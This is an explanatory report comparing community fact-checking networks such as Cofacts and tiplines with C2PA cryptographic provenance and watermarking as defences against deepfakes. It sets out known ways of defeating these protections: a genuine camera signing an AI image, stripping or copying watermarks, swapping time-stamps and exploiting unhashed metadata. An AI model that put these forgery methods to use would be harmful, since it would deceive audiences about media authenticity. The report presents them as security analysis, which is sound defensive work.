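# Community Verification Networks and Cryptographic Provenance as Defences Against Synthetic Media

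## What does each approach try to establish?

Synthetic media are audio, images or video that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered. Many are harmless, but others are used for fraud and political deception, and two broad kinds of defence have developed against these. In community verification, people forward suspicious items to volunteers, professional fact-checkers or a trusted local institution, who investigate and reply. In cryptographic provenance, the camera, editing program or AI generator that produces a file attaches a signed record of its origin. Some generators also hide a watermark, a machine-readable signal, in the pixels or the sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes the main standard for signed records, which are known publicly as Content Credentials. The two defences mostly address different questions, although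 people often treat them as rivals.

### One voice note, four questions

In late May 2026, a video spread in Nigeria that appears to show the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, playing three leaked WhatsApp voice notes from President Bola Tinubu. The speaker says he is sure of re-election, has asked the opposition politician Peter Obi to step down, will borrow more from the World Bank, and would rather not end the country's insecurity because it helps his party raise money.

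Suppose a cousin forwards one of those notes to a family WhatsApp group, with no link or source. The family might ask who made the file, whether the maker used AI, whether Tinubu spoke the words, and whether the claims are true, such as that the government is about to borrow more. They can't reliably infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. A forger can use a cloned voice to make a true statement, a politician can lie in a genuine recording, an impressionist can fake a president without any software, and a campaign team might use AI only to remove traffic noise from a real speech.

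In *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026), the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa tackled the third question mostly by ordinary reporting, after a member of the public sent it a copy of the video over WhatsApp. Its checkers found the original on Otse's Instagram account. In that version he is reacting to an old campaign clip about electricity, and there are no voice notes. They then compared the notes with two genuine Tinubu speeches and noticed that the suspect voice spoke fast, without breaths, and broke off mid-word.

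Dubawa also tried detectors, programs that estimate from a file's signal whether AI made or altered it. One, Hiya, gave the three notes authenticity scores of 45, 2 and 48 out of 100, and the genuine speeches 97 and 77. Dubawa took the scores as confirmation. That is fair for the second note, but 45 and 48 are near the middle of the scale and would not be enough for a verdict without the Instagram original.

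Finding out who made the file took longer, and the government got it wrong at first. Bayo Onanuga, a presidential adviser, correctly called the audio fake but then demanded Otse's prosecution for spreading it. According to *Presidency goofs, falsely accuses VDM over doctored 'Tinubu audio'*, by the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, an unidentified person had spliced the fabricated audio onto the opening of Otse's real video. ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* reported that police later arrested a suspect.

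### What a record, a detector and a person can settle

| Question | Provenance record | Detector | Human checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made this file? | Identifies the signer, if the file still carries a record | No | Sometimes, by tracing the earliest copy |
| Did the maker use AI? | Yes, if the tool recorded it | An estimate, weaker on noisy or compressed sound | Sometimes, by finding the original |
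| Did the person say it? | Only through trust in the signer | No, though strong signs of AI count against it | Often, from original footage, witnesses or the speaker's office |
| Is the claim true? | No | No | Yes, where evidence exists |

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. Its promoters are explicit about its limits. C2PA (2025) states that a valid Content Credential shows that the record is well formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by someone on a known trust list. It also states that the standard does not judge whether the recorded information is true. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, says the system does not detect deepfakes, because software that reads the records runs no AI check and only extracts what the creator or publisher put there. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a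 study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, adds that confidence in the content ultimately depends on confidence in whoever signed it.

If the Nigerian presidency signed its recordings, the family could confirm that a real speech was genuine. The forged voice note would arrive without a provenance record, but that proves little as long as genuine voice notes also lack one.

Verification means using evidence from outside the file to find out whether an item, or the claim it carries, is true. Some practitioners use the word more narrowly. In *Year of elections*, Raina describes India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which she heads, as having a mandate "to verify and not fact-check". The unit works out whether AI was used to make or alter a recording, and draws on fact-checks by its 12 partner media organisations for the claim itself. So even when people do the checking, one group may determine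 whether AI was used and another whether the claim is true.

A deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a real recording of a person or event. A cheapfake is misleading media made with ordinary editing, or a real recording with a false caption or context. Usage varies. Raina's unit counts ordinary footage with an AI voiceover as a cheapfake, though the AI voice makes it synthetic media. The American government's term "synthetic content", which Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* quotes from a Biden executive order, covers text and significant alteration by any algorithm. The Tinubu video combined genuine footage of Otse at the start with a deepfake of the president after it.

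Cheapfakes are where the file-based tools have least to offer. A detector that looks for traces of AI will find none in a real photograph of the wrong riot, and a perfectly valid Content Credential can sit on that photograph while the caption lies about it. (A record of the date and place would help, if someone looked.)

Detectors also depend heavily on the quality of the file, and recordings shared in family WhatsApp groups are rarely clean. anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, a report from the human rights organisation WITNESS, describe an alleged recording of Russia's president that experts could assess with some confidence because it had one speaker and no background noise, whereas loud music obscured the evidence in a clip attributed to the president of Georgia.

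### Why WhatsApp cannot label the note

WhatsApp cannot put a warning on the forged voice note before the family plays it, because its messages are end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* explains that the sender's phone scrambles a message before it leaves the device, and only the phones in the chat hold the key to unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass along the scrambled version, so they cannot distinguish a forged recording of a president from any other voice note. The company cannot run a detector on the note there, search it for a watermark, or recognise it as a file that a fact-checker has already debunked.

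The inspecting software could run on the phones themselves and check content before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. WhatsApp, which has three billion users, lists this "client-side scanning" among the government "bad ideas" that it says would weaken privacy.

One label works under encryption because it doesn't depend on a message's content. Every WhatsApp message carries a hidden counter that goes up with each forward, according to *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* by WABetaInfo, a site that tracks the app's features. A much-forwarded message shows a double arrow, from which the family can learn that the note has travelled a long way, but not whether it is real. WhatsApp also restricts how widely people can pass such messages on. In a reply published by the Mozilla Foundation as *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, it said that the limits affect many harmless messages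 too, since it cannot read any of them. The label is also often missing. *Don’t Break the Chain* found that in Brazilian public groups, 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the "forwarded many times" flag did not.

In 2026 WhatsApp began testing an "AI content" label for Channels, its one-to-many broadcast feature, but the label does not cover family group chats. Channel owners can apply it themselves, and according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*, WhatsApp may add it automatically when it detects AI material.

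Encryption does not stop people in a chat from showing a voice note to an outsider, and tiplines rely on this. A tipline is a messaging account to which anyone can forward a suspicious item and receive a check in reply. When someone forwards the note, the checkers can listen to it without anyone breaking or weakening the encryption, though the sender gives up some privacy. WhatsApp does not consider messages to a business end-to-end encrypted when the business stores them with Meta, and the same rule would apply to a tipline that stored its messages this way.

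The larger drawback is that the method starts only when somebody in the family has a doubt and acts on it. Provenance could in principle work without anyone having a doubt, because the recipient's phone can read a record inside the file, provided the record is still there when the file arrives and the app displays it.

### Who counts as "grassroots"

Community verification networks differ in who answers the public's queries. At Taiwan's Cofacts, volunteers write the replies. At most tiplines, the public submits material and professional fact-checkers assess it. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in India's general election, has its own reviewers and sends difficult files to outside forensic experts. The Indian news site The Quint runs a WhatsApp tipline from its newsroom, where a query about an AI-made recording of Barack Obama praising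 India contributed to a published fact-check. Churches and radio stations mainly lend trust and distribution, since priests and presenters are seldom equipped to examine an audio file but are already familiar to their congregations and audiences.

"Community" therefore refers to the judges in one case, the people who notice and submit content in another, and the messengers in a third, so evidence about one does not easily apply to the others. A tipline is limited by the number of paid checkers it can keep, while Cofacts depends on the skill and stamina of its volunteers. The accuracy of what a church shares depends on whoever supplies the check, and a church can spread a wrong answer as effectively as a right one.

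### Six yardsticks

Six measures make it possible to compare volunteers in Taipei with a signing chip in a camera.

- Reach: the share of people who meet a suspicious item and also see a check or a provenance signal about it.
- Speed: the time from an item's first circulation to the first answer its recipients can read.
- Accuracy: the share of answers that are right, with separate counts for fakes missed and genuine recordings wrongly condemned.
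- Effect on belief: the change in how many people believe a false item, or disbelieve a genuine one, after seeing the answer.
- Cost: the money and labour behind each answer, and who supplies them.
- Behaviour in low-resource settings: how much of the other five survives cheap phones, compressed files, little money, few tools in the local language and no forensic experts nearby.

Digital signatures can be very accurate for the files that carry them even if almost no files do, and a tipline's record covers only what people thought to send it. The approaches also differ in speed. A file that leaves the camera with a provenance record can be checked immediately, while Dubawa's check gives figures for the clip's spread as of 29 May, two days after it went viral and after the presidency had already accused the wrong man. But checking a provenance record settles only what the record covers, and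 the family mostly wanted to know whether Tinubu had said what was in the clip.

Accuracy has two error counts because the second kind of error, condemning a genuine recording, has its own beneficiaries.

### The liar's dividend

A family that learns the Tinubu notes were forged also learns that a forger can imitate the president's voice. If the next damaging recording is real, he can more easily dismiss it as AI-made. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, named this advantage the liar's dividend and argued that it grows in proportion to success in educating the public about deepfakes. If they are right, each debunk and each school lesson on spotting fakes adds a little to it.

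Politicians have noticed that they can dismiss real footage as AI-generated. In August 2026 a surveillance camera caught Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, going through a voter's mailbox. His office confirmed that the video showed him, but Fine later told a reporter, "It might have been an AI video" (Goodwin, 2026, *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, Washington Post). Early experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this tactic works for video, though Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that it helped politicians more than apologising did.

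Goodwin's main story is harder, because nobody knows whether anyone in it is lying, or who. A 25-second clip seems to show Jeremy Moss, a Michigan state senator running for Congress, saying that his campaign's purpose is to secure American support for Israel. Moss calls it manipulated or fabricated. The forensic specialist Hany Farid ran it through his company's detection model and found no sign of AI. He heard no splices, and the metadata pointed to an iPhone. Yet neither he nor a second analyst could authenticate the clip, and neither ran a biometric match on the voice. One political group posted it with captions that included words nobody can hear in the recording. The post drew at least 1.5 million views.

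A defence that only catches fakes is of little use here, because finding no sign of AI does not show that a recording is genuine. A guilty speaker and an innocent one could both still say it was faked. To vindicate a recording, someone has to produce positive evidence: the original file, the person who made it, a second recording from across the room, or a signed record from the moment of capture. The best argument for provenance is that a signed record exists before any dispute and doesn't depend on a witness who is willing to come forward.

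Cryptographic provenance can also disadvantage people whose devices do not sign what they record. IPTC hopes that in future the absence of a C2PA record will itself be a signal that content might not be trustworthy. Young and colleagues, however, want more work on media literacy and on how provenance is displayed, so that genuine media without it do not lose credibility. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone tampers with the signals so that an authentic recording looks synthetic. If IPTC's hope were realised, a villager could film a beating on a cheap phone that does not sign its recordings, and the attacker could cite the missing credential in his defence.

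## How does cryptographic provenance work, and can it be forged?

A Content Credential is hard to alter but easy to delete. People have produced false ones, but the known cases did not involve breaking the cryptography. In one, a photographer got a genuine camera to sign an AI image. In another, researchers changed part of a file that the signature did not cover.

### One photograph, from camera to viewer

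Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded market with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short string of digits that a fixed algorithm derives from the file's bytes. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, allows three algorithms from the SHA-2 family. SHA-256, which produces the shortest hash of the three, always yields 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a word or a film.

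A hash changes completely if the input changes at all. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Altering one byte of the flood picture changes its hash just as thoroughly, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different picture with the same hash.

The camera then writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might name the camera, another might hold a thumbnail, and another records the action "created". A further assertion contains the picture's hash, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the record to exactly those bytes.

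Next, the camera compiles a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that it stores. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature, but can't use the public key to sign anything. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the picture file. A manifest can't contain a hash of itself, so the camera skips the manifest's bytes when it hashes the file. C2PA calls the skipped bytes an exclusion range.

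Viewers also need to know whose key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that vets applicants, issues a certificate confirming that a public key belongs to a particular signer. Websites identify themselves to browsers with the same kind of certificate. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. If the camera is online, it can get a time-stamp, in which a separate authority signs the current time together with the camera's signature. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

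Back at the newspaper, a picture editor crops and brightens the photograph. This changes the bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches, and the editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits. The program also copies the camera's manifest into the new file and adds an ingredient assertion, which identifies the original photograph and contains a hash of that manifest. If revealing the location would endanger the photographer, the newspaper can remove the location assertion from the camera's manifest, as long as the new manifest declares the removal.

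The viewer can check only the newest hard binding, because the cropped file no longer contains the original pixels. For the step from original to crop, the viewer relies on the editing program to have checked the original when opening it and recorded the result.

The viewer's software, called a validator, repeats the calculations and compares the results. It also follows the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. Different kinds of tampering show up at different points:

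| What someone does | What the validator finds |
|---|---|
| Darkens one pixel | The picture's hash does not match the hard binding |
| Changes the camera's name in an assertion | The assertion's hash does not match the claim |
| Rewrites the claim to fit the change | The signature fails |
| Moves the manifest to another picture | The hard binding does not match that picture |
| Signs a fake with a home-made certificate | The certificate leads to no authority on the trust list |
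| Deletes the whole manifest | Nothing to check |

### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential from a trusted signer shows that the holder of a particular key signed its statements and that the hashed bytes have not changed since. The signer is usually a product rather than a person. In version 2.0 of the specification, C2PA narrowed its trust model to the devices and programs that produce the records. It treats the photographer's identity as optional and leaves others to define how a credential should express it.

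The signer does not vouch for everything in the file. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which can include text that a user typed in. Even if the hash covers a location in the camera's ordinary metadata, that location counts as the signer's statement only if the signer also copied it into a created assertion. Someone who sees a place name beside a valid signature could easily assume that the signer vouches for it when they do not.

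A camera that is working properly can still sign a misleading picture. C2PA's security document describes someone photographing an image on a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but viewers could mistake a film scene of a flooded market for a real event.

### When the record is missing

According to the same document, C2PA "does not offer any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests". Manifests can also be lost without an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip them, and that signing is voluntary. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a picture is fake.

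C2PA's remedy is a soft binding, which identifies a picture by its content and so can still work after the bytes change. One kind is a watermark that carries an identification number. The other is a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from a simplified version of the picture, so a slightly altered copy gives the same code or a similar one.

Recovery works only if the signer has stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. To recover the manifest for a stripped picture, software reads the watermark or computes the fingerprint, sends it to the repository, and retrieves the stored copy. C2PA calls credentials backed up this way "durable."

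Recovering a manifest doesn't show whether the copy is faithful to the original. If a website removed the manifest but left the picture unchanged, the manifest's hash can still match. If a messaging app compressed the picture, the hash won't match, but a malicious edit would also cause a mismatch. Someone then has to compare the copy with whatever the manifest records about the original, such as a thumbnail.

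Two different pictures can share a fingerprint, and an attacker may be able to create such a match deliberately, so C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found by fingerprint. Fetching records from the internet also carries a privacy risk, because an attacker who runs the server can log who looked at a picture. C2PA warns that this could endanger people in countries that prosecute viewers of certain material.

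### How watermarks differ from signatures

An invisible watermark sits in the content itself. Google's SynthID for images uses a trained encoder to add a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels after the AI has generated the picture, and a matching decoder looks for that pattern. The pattern usually survives recompression, format conversion and the loss of the file's metadata, any of which would defeat a hard binding.

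Watermark detection is probabilistic. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in each image. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder recovered at least 75% of the bits (192). A decoder guessing at random on an unmarked image would get about 128 right, with a standard deviation of 8. Since 192 is eight standard deviations above that average, chance matches should be extremely rare. The rule also tolerates some damage to the watermark, because up to a quarter of the bits can be wrong.

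A signature is much harder to fake than a watermark because it does not tolerate changes to the data it covers. Watermarks can be both removed and forged. Young and colleagues cite methods that strip them from images and sound almost perfectly, with little loss of quality, and Nemecek's team cites attacks that copy a watermark from one picture to another. A watermark also holds little information, often just a reference number or an indication that a particular company's AI made the picture, whereas a manifest can hold a full editing history.

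Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but companies have reason to restrict their watermark decoders, because an attacker who can query one repeatedly can learn how to defeat it. A watermark is present only if the AI system's developer added one, and someone making a malicious deepfake with an open-source model can leave it out. A missing watermark, like a missing credential, is therefore little evidence of whether media is authentic.

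### The 2026 security analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside criticism of C2PA so far. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member at the US National Security Agency. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme through which C2PA certifies products. They also did a formal analysis, describing the protocol mathematically and searching for ways an attacker could interfere with it.

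One group of researchers interprets C2PA as making only two security promises. They tested these and three other goals they think any such system needs, and report that C2PA fails all five.

| Goal | Does C2PA promise it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect tampering with the record | Yes | Some accept signatures from keys known to be compromised |
| Validators detect changes to the bytes under the hash | Yes | The same |
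| Camera and validator agree on the time-stamp | No | An attacker can replace it unnoticed |
| Validators agree with one another | No | One passes a file that another rejects |
| Validators detect any change to the file | No | Some bytes lie outside the hash |

Both broken promises stem from problems with revocation. When an attacker gets control of a signing key, its certificate authority or owner is supposed to revoke the certificate, and validators are supposed to stop accepting it. But C2PA makes checking for revocation optional. In the team's example, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

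C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits sends an online query about a particular certificate, which could reveal something about what a person is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could download lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, and that this would protect privacy better. If they are right, C2PA has given up an essential safeguard for a benefit it could have had anyway. C2PA assumes in its threat model that attackers start without private keys, but it also expects them to try to get some, so it needs a dependable response for when they succeed.

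Someone can swap the time-stamp on a signed recording for another, because the time-stamp protects the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. An honest time-stamping authority only signs the present time, so the swap should make a recording look newer, not older. This can still do harm. C2PA's own security document gives the example of someone re-stamping a video of a significant statement so that it seems to come after an event it actually preceded.

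To test changes outside the hash, the team used a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, which had put its location data in a range excluded from the hash. They altered the location, and a conforming validator displayed the false one without a warning. Under version 2.3 of the specification, manufacturers should include such metadata in the hash where possible. The version also defines a notice for files with extra excluded ranges, but whether an ordinary viewer would see it depends on the app.

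Genuine files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but no longer did a year later, although nobody had changed it. This matters for archives because US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. In a September 2025 paper, before the study came out, it answered earlier critics by pointing to three decades of experience with the same kind of certificate and to its conformance programme, which it said allows third-party testing. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification rests largely on companies' own reports, with no examination of how the product works, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. They credit the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 with adopting some of their suggestions, but say that version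 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

The team found no fault with the standard signature algorithms that C2PA uses (ECDSA, RSA-PSS and Ed25519). They describe the underlying cryptography as battle-tested and trace the failures to the way C2PA integrates it. C2PA's threat model excludes attacks by quantum computers. Version 2.3 permits none of the post-quantum signatures designed to resist such attacks, and C2PA does not appear to have announced a plan to add them. *Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Musings on Digital Identity, 2026) reports the publication of a standard for using one such signature, ML-DSA, in the format that C2PA relies on, which removes one obstacle to adding them.

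### When the record and the watermark disagree

A picture can carry a manifest and a watermark that contradict each other, which Nemecek and colleagues call an "Integrity Clash". The manifest describes ordinary human editing, the watermark marks the picture as AI-made, and each passes its own test. This happens because the validator checks the signed record, the watermark decoder checks the pixels, and neither uses the other's result.

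One team generated 500 images with an AI model and watermarked them. They then signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the AI origin, and another with a manifest that described an edit but left out the AI origin. C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made an image, so the second manifest was allowed and its signature was valid. A viewer who checked only the manifest would have taken the picture for an edited photograph.

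However, the team signed with a certificate it had made itself, so a validator that follows C2PA's trust list would report the signer as untrusted. To pass that check too, a forger would need a listed product that signs an AI image without recording the image's origin. The Nikon case suggests this is possible, but the experiment didn't measure how often it would work.

One proposed defence against forgery is to check an image's provenance metadata against its watermark and flag contradictions. In a test on 3,500 images, this joint check classified every image correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot. Checking images in practice would be harder, because the team had added the watermarks itself and held the decoder, whereas a newsroom or a phone app would need access to the decoders of many companies.

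A forger could also remove the watermark before signing. The missing watermark should raise no suspicion, because a genuine camera photograph has no AI watermark either, though Nemecek and colleagues argue that removing it leaves a visible gap in one layer. The joint check would catch careless forgers and people who don't know their picture has a watermark. These may be a large share of cases.

### Which combinations deserve confidence

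Young and colleagues tried to work out when a viewer can rely on these signals. They considered a file with all three protections (a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint) that someone had created and signed on secure servers. They then listed the results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors, and arrived at 60 combinations. Twenty of them justify high confidence, and all twenty fall into two situations:

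- The manifest is still in the file, the signature is valid, and the hash matches.
- The manifest is gone, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

High confidence depends on the exact hash, so neither a watermark nor a fingerprint is enough alone, though investigators can use a fingerprint as a lead. The report predicts that most files will have no usable record for some time, until C2PA is more common.

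The study recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because partial information can mislead in both directions. Someone who wanted to discredit the flood photograph could run it through an AI editor that makes a trivial change and adds a watermark. A tool that reads only the watermark might then label the whole picture AI-generated. A full manifest would show which small area had changed, ideally next to a thumbnail of the original, so the viewer could judge whether the change mattered.

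Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a study summary from February 2026, states that high confidence is not feasible when a conventional offline device, such as a camera, adds the provenance record. The device's owner may be able to tamper with the software that writes the manifest, or get another program to use its key, producing a valid signature on a false statement. Laptops and desktop computers are especially exposed because the owner usually has full control of the system. Modern phones are more secure because Android and iOS can confirm that nobody has modified the device. For other cameras, Microsoft proposes a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that the owner can't easily alter. The study also says that offline signing has to become widely available, because people often record important events where the internet is slow or cut off.

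Since version 2.3, a certificate can indicate how secure the signing device is. App designers still have to decide how to show this to viewers, and Young and colleagues worry that each platform will do it differently.

Even Microsoft's strongest result depends on an up-to-date list of trusted signers. In one of the study's scenarios, a forger signs an AI image with a certificate stolen from someone's device, and a good validator rejects the image if someone has noticed and reported the theft. In the Nikon case, Adobe's tool accepted the signature even after revocation.

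## How does Taiwan's Cofacts check a forwarded message, and how good are its answers?

Cofacts' volunteers can check a message without a signed record in the file. On forwarded text, their answers have mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers and have often come sooner. However, the best evidence for this ends in 2021, and much of it reflects the work of one very active account. Images and recordings are harder for Cofacts to check, and it has no documented procedure for deepfakes.

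### From LINE to the volunteers and back

In early 2026 LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app, announced that from 27 April people could no longer upload new videos to the notes in their chats. The announcement was genuine, but people who received it second-hand had reason to question it, and at least three versions reached Cofacts.

Someone who doubts a message forwards it to Cofacts' chatbot on LINE. The bot searches a database of earlier submissions for the same or similar text. If it finds a match that volunteers have answered, it sends back their replies immediately. Otherwise the person can submit the message, which joins a public list on Cofacts' website.

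Anyone with a registered username can then answer. Cofacts does not vet its volunteers or ask for their real names, according to Chen's (2026) case study in Internet Policy Review, *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*. It encourages but doesn't require them to cite sources. The volunteer labels the message as misinformation, correct information, opinion or not fact-checkable, and explains why. Other users can vote the reply up or down, or write a competing one.

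The bot sends new replies to the person who asked, using a notification feature that LINE normally charges for but gives Cofacts for free (Stempeck 2023, *Democratizing Fact-Checking with Cofacts*, drawing on interviews with the founders in mid-2022). The bot also asks whether the reply was useful and why. Volunteers can read these comments and write a new reply with a clearer explanation or better references.

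The first version of the LINE announcement on Cofacts was a screenshot of the company's help page, which a volunteer marked as true with a link to the official notice. The second was a screenshot of a social media post saying that the change mainly affected Taiwanese users, although LINE's notice says the company had already made the change in Japan and Thailand. The third was a plain-text entry. The second and third had no human reply. Each had an automatic AI analysis that suggested checking whether LINE had made an official announcement, which the volunteer had already done for the first.

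Hoaxes often change form. *Open-Source Practices Against Information Manipulation* (Johnson and Su, 2026), a conference talk by Cofacts' founder and a long-time contributor, describes the same hoax changing between text, screenshots and videos. A volunteer has to handle each new form that the software fails to recognise.

### An open project

Cofacts grew out of g0v (pronounced "gov-zero"), a Taiwanese community of programmers and other volunteers who build public-interest software in the open. Johnson Liang, a software developer, started the project in 2016 with co-founder Billion Lee. Their first bot added words like "debunk" to a user's message and searched the web, but the top results were as likely to come from content farms as from reliable sources. Liang had also seen the inbox of MyGoPen, another fact-checking account. Nieman Lab reported in 2018 that its administrators were struggling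 to answer a flood of nearly identical requests one at a time. With a shared database, a volunteer could answer a rumour once and the bot could repeat the answer to everyone else who asked.

The people who do the work make most of the decisions, which g0v calls a "do-ocracy". Contributors discuss new features, funding proposals and policies in public. In 2023 the core team set up a legal body, the Taiwan Facts & Technology Association, to make fundraising easier. Chen also writes that nobody can buy Cofacts because it is not a legal entity. This seems to conflict with the association's existence, unless the community and its software count as separate from it.

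Cofacts lets others reuse nearly everything, including its code, messages and replies. Anyone who agrees to credit the community can download its dataset, *line msg fact check tw*, which Cofacts listed at 13.8 million rows in September 2024. Cofacts says investigative reporters and the security company Trend Micro's anti-fraud bot use its data. LINE's own fact-checking account, which opened in 2019, matches forwarded messages against checks by Cofacts and professional organisations, and a Thai group runs a local version of the whole system. Cofacts' answers, including any mistakes, therefore reach well beyond the users of its own bot.

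Cofacts shows several answers because of the same outlook. It tells visitors, "We believe there is no omniscient judge." Volunteers can publish conflicting replies to one message, and the reader decides between them. Chen sees a democratic strength in this but also a weakness, since Cofacts doesn't guarantee that any particular reply is accurate. It also doesn't try to keep out biased or organised contributors in advance, and relies on other people to notice bad replies and contest them publicly.

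Volunteers give competing answers less often than Cofacts' policy suggests. In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman (2023) looked at 643 requests that both Cofacts and professional fact-checkers had dealt with. About 61% had one Cofacts answer and 28% had two, and in 615 of the 643 every true-or-false verdict was the same. So most people who ask get one volunteer's view. Others can object to it, but that is a useful safeguard only if people are reading the replies.

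### When the bot joins the family chat

Auntie Meiyu, a LINE bot from the Taiwanese company Gogolook, is one of the projects that reuse Cofacts' data. A family can add it to a group chat, where it responds when somebody posts a rumour it recognises. People can also add Cofacts' own bot to a closed LINE chat. A bot in the group can respond even if nobody there has doubts, but members give up some privacy because it has to see what they post to recognise a rumour. A person who forwards one message reveals only that message.

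A correction inside the group is also public. If an aunt shares a supposed cancer cure with her family, a bot may correct her in front of her nieces, whereas only she would see the answer if she asked the bot privately. She may be grateful for the correction, or she may stop posting and still believe in the cure.

In *Checking Facts by a Bot*, an anthropological study of Cofacts, Lee, Boyer and colleagues (2024) place the project in this kind of family tension. They argue that conflict between generations over values and what makes a good life underlies the fight against online rumours. On their account, Cofacts gives younger people a way to challenge their parents about what counts as a fact and to reopen conversations that had stopped. This is their interpretation of why people take part, and it doesn't measure how often older relatives change their minds.

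The founders know that Cofacts' lack of authority is a problem. Lee told Stempeck that users sometimes ask, "Why should my 90-year-old grandma trust you?" Cofacts encourages volunteers to write as they would to friends and family. Volunteers can also write several versions of a reply to see which one people find convincing.

### Were the volunteers faster?

Zhao and Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional organisations, MyGoPen (by then no longer a volunteer project) and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They had more than 60,000 requests and 55,000 answers from Cofacts, and 2,631 professional articles, none later than mid-2021. To find rumours that both sides had checked, they first scored the text of each Cofacts request against the titles and summaries of the professional articles using Jaro-Winkler similarity. This score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many characters two texts share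 in roughly the same order, with a bonus for a shared opening. They kept pairs that scored at least 0.6 and appeared within 45 days of each other.

The matches cover 1,222 professional articles, or 46.4% of the total, but only 1,496 Cofacts checks, or 2.4%. Political messages are especially scarce among the matches, with 77 out of 4,308. The true overlap must be larger, because two native speakers judged 37 of 100 pairs that scored below 0.6 to be about the same issue. They found only two wrong among 100 pairs that scored above 0.7. But nobody tested the pairs between 0.6 and 0.7, which the study includes, so some of its matches may be false.

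In 897 of the matched pairs, a professional article already existed when the request reached Cofacts. Volunteers answered 454 of these requests with a link to the article. In the other 879 pairs, professionals had not yet published anything, and Cofacts answered before they did in 754 (86%).

The 86% includes cases where Cofacts was only a few hours ahead. Counted in whole days, Cofacts was ahead in 618 cases, level in 196 and behind in 65. Response times are also measured from when the rumour reached Cofacts, and the professionals may not have heard of it until later. The 879 cases exclude, by design, every rumour that the professionals had covered before anyone asked Cofacts about it. With those included, Cofacts answered first in 754 of 1,776 pairs, or 42%.

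The volunteers' speed advantage also shrank with harder questions. The professionals answered first in 40 of the 184 cases that neither side answered within a day, compared with 25 of the 695 cases that at least one side answered within that time.

The median Cofacts reply took 17 minutes when a professional check existed before the request, and about 12 hours longer when professionals never covered the rumour. Zhao and Naaman warn against attributing the whole difference to the professional check, since professionals may avoid the trickiest rumours. Still, finding a link is quicker than doing the research, and many of Cofacts' fastest answers depended on the work of professional fact-checkers.

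The founders told Stempeck that they aim to stay minutes or even seconds behind a rumour. That is realistic for a rumour already in the database, but about 44% of all replies in the 2021 data came more than a day after the request.

### How accurate were they?

Zhao and Naaman treated the professional verdict as correct and counted how often Cofacts agreed with it. Where Cofacts had several verdicts, they took the majority. They excluded rumours that professionals had checked first, because volunteers could have copied the answer, and cases where a user had asked Cofacts to confirm a professional fact-check. Cofacts agreed with the professionals on 317 of the remaining 321 requests, or 98.8%.

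Professionals had rated 309 of the 321 messages false, so a bot that called every message false would have scored 96.3%. Cofacts did better, since it also labelled all 12 true messages correctly. But making no errors on 12 messages is compatible with a real error rate as high as about one in five, so the sample is too small to show how often Cofacts labels a true message false.

In all four disagreements, Cofacts said true and the professionals said false, and none is a glaring mistake:

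- On a story about a church, both sides gave similar explanations and chose different labels.
- A haze warning had different answers because the two sides checked it at different times.
- They disagreed about whether voters had to wear masks at polling stations.
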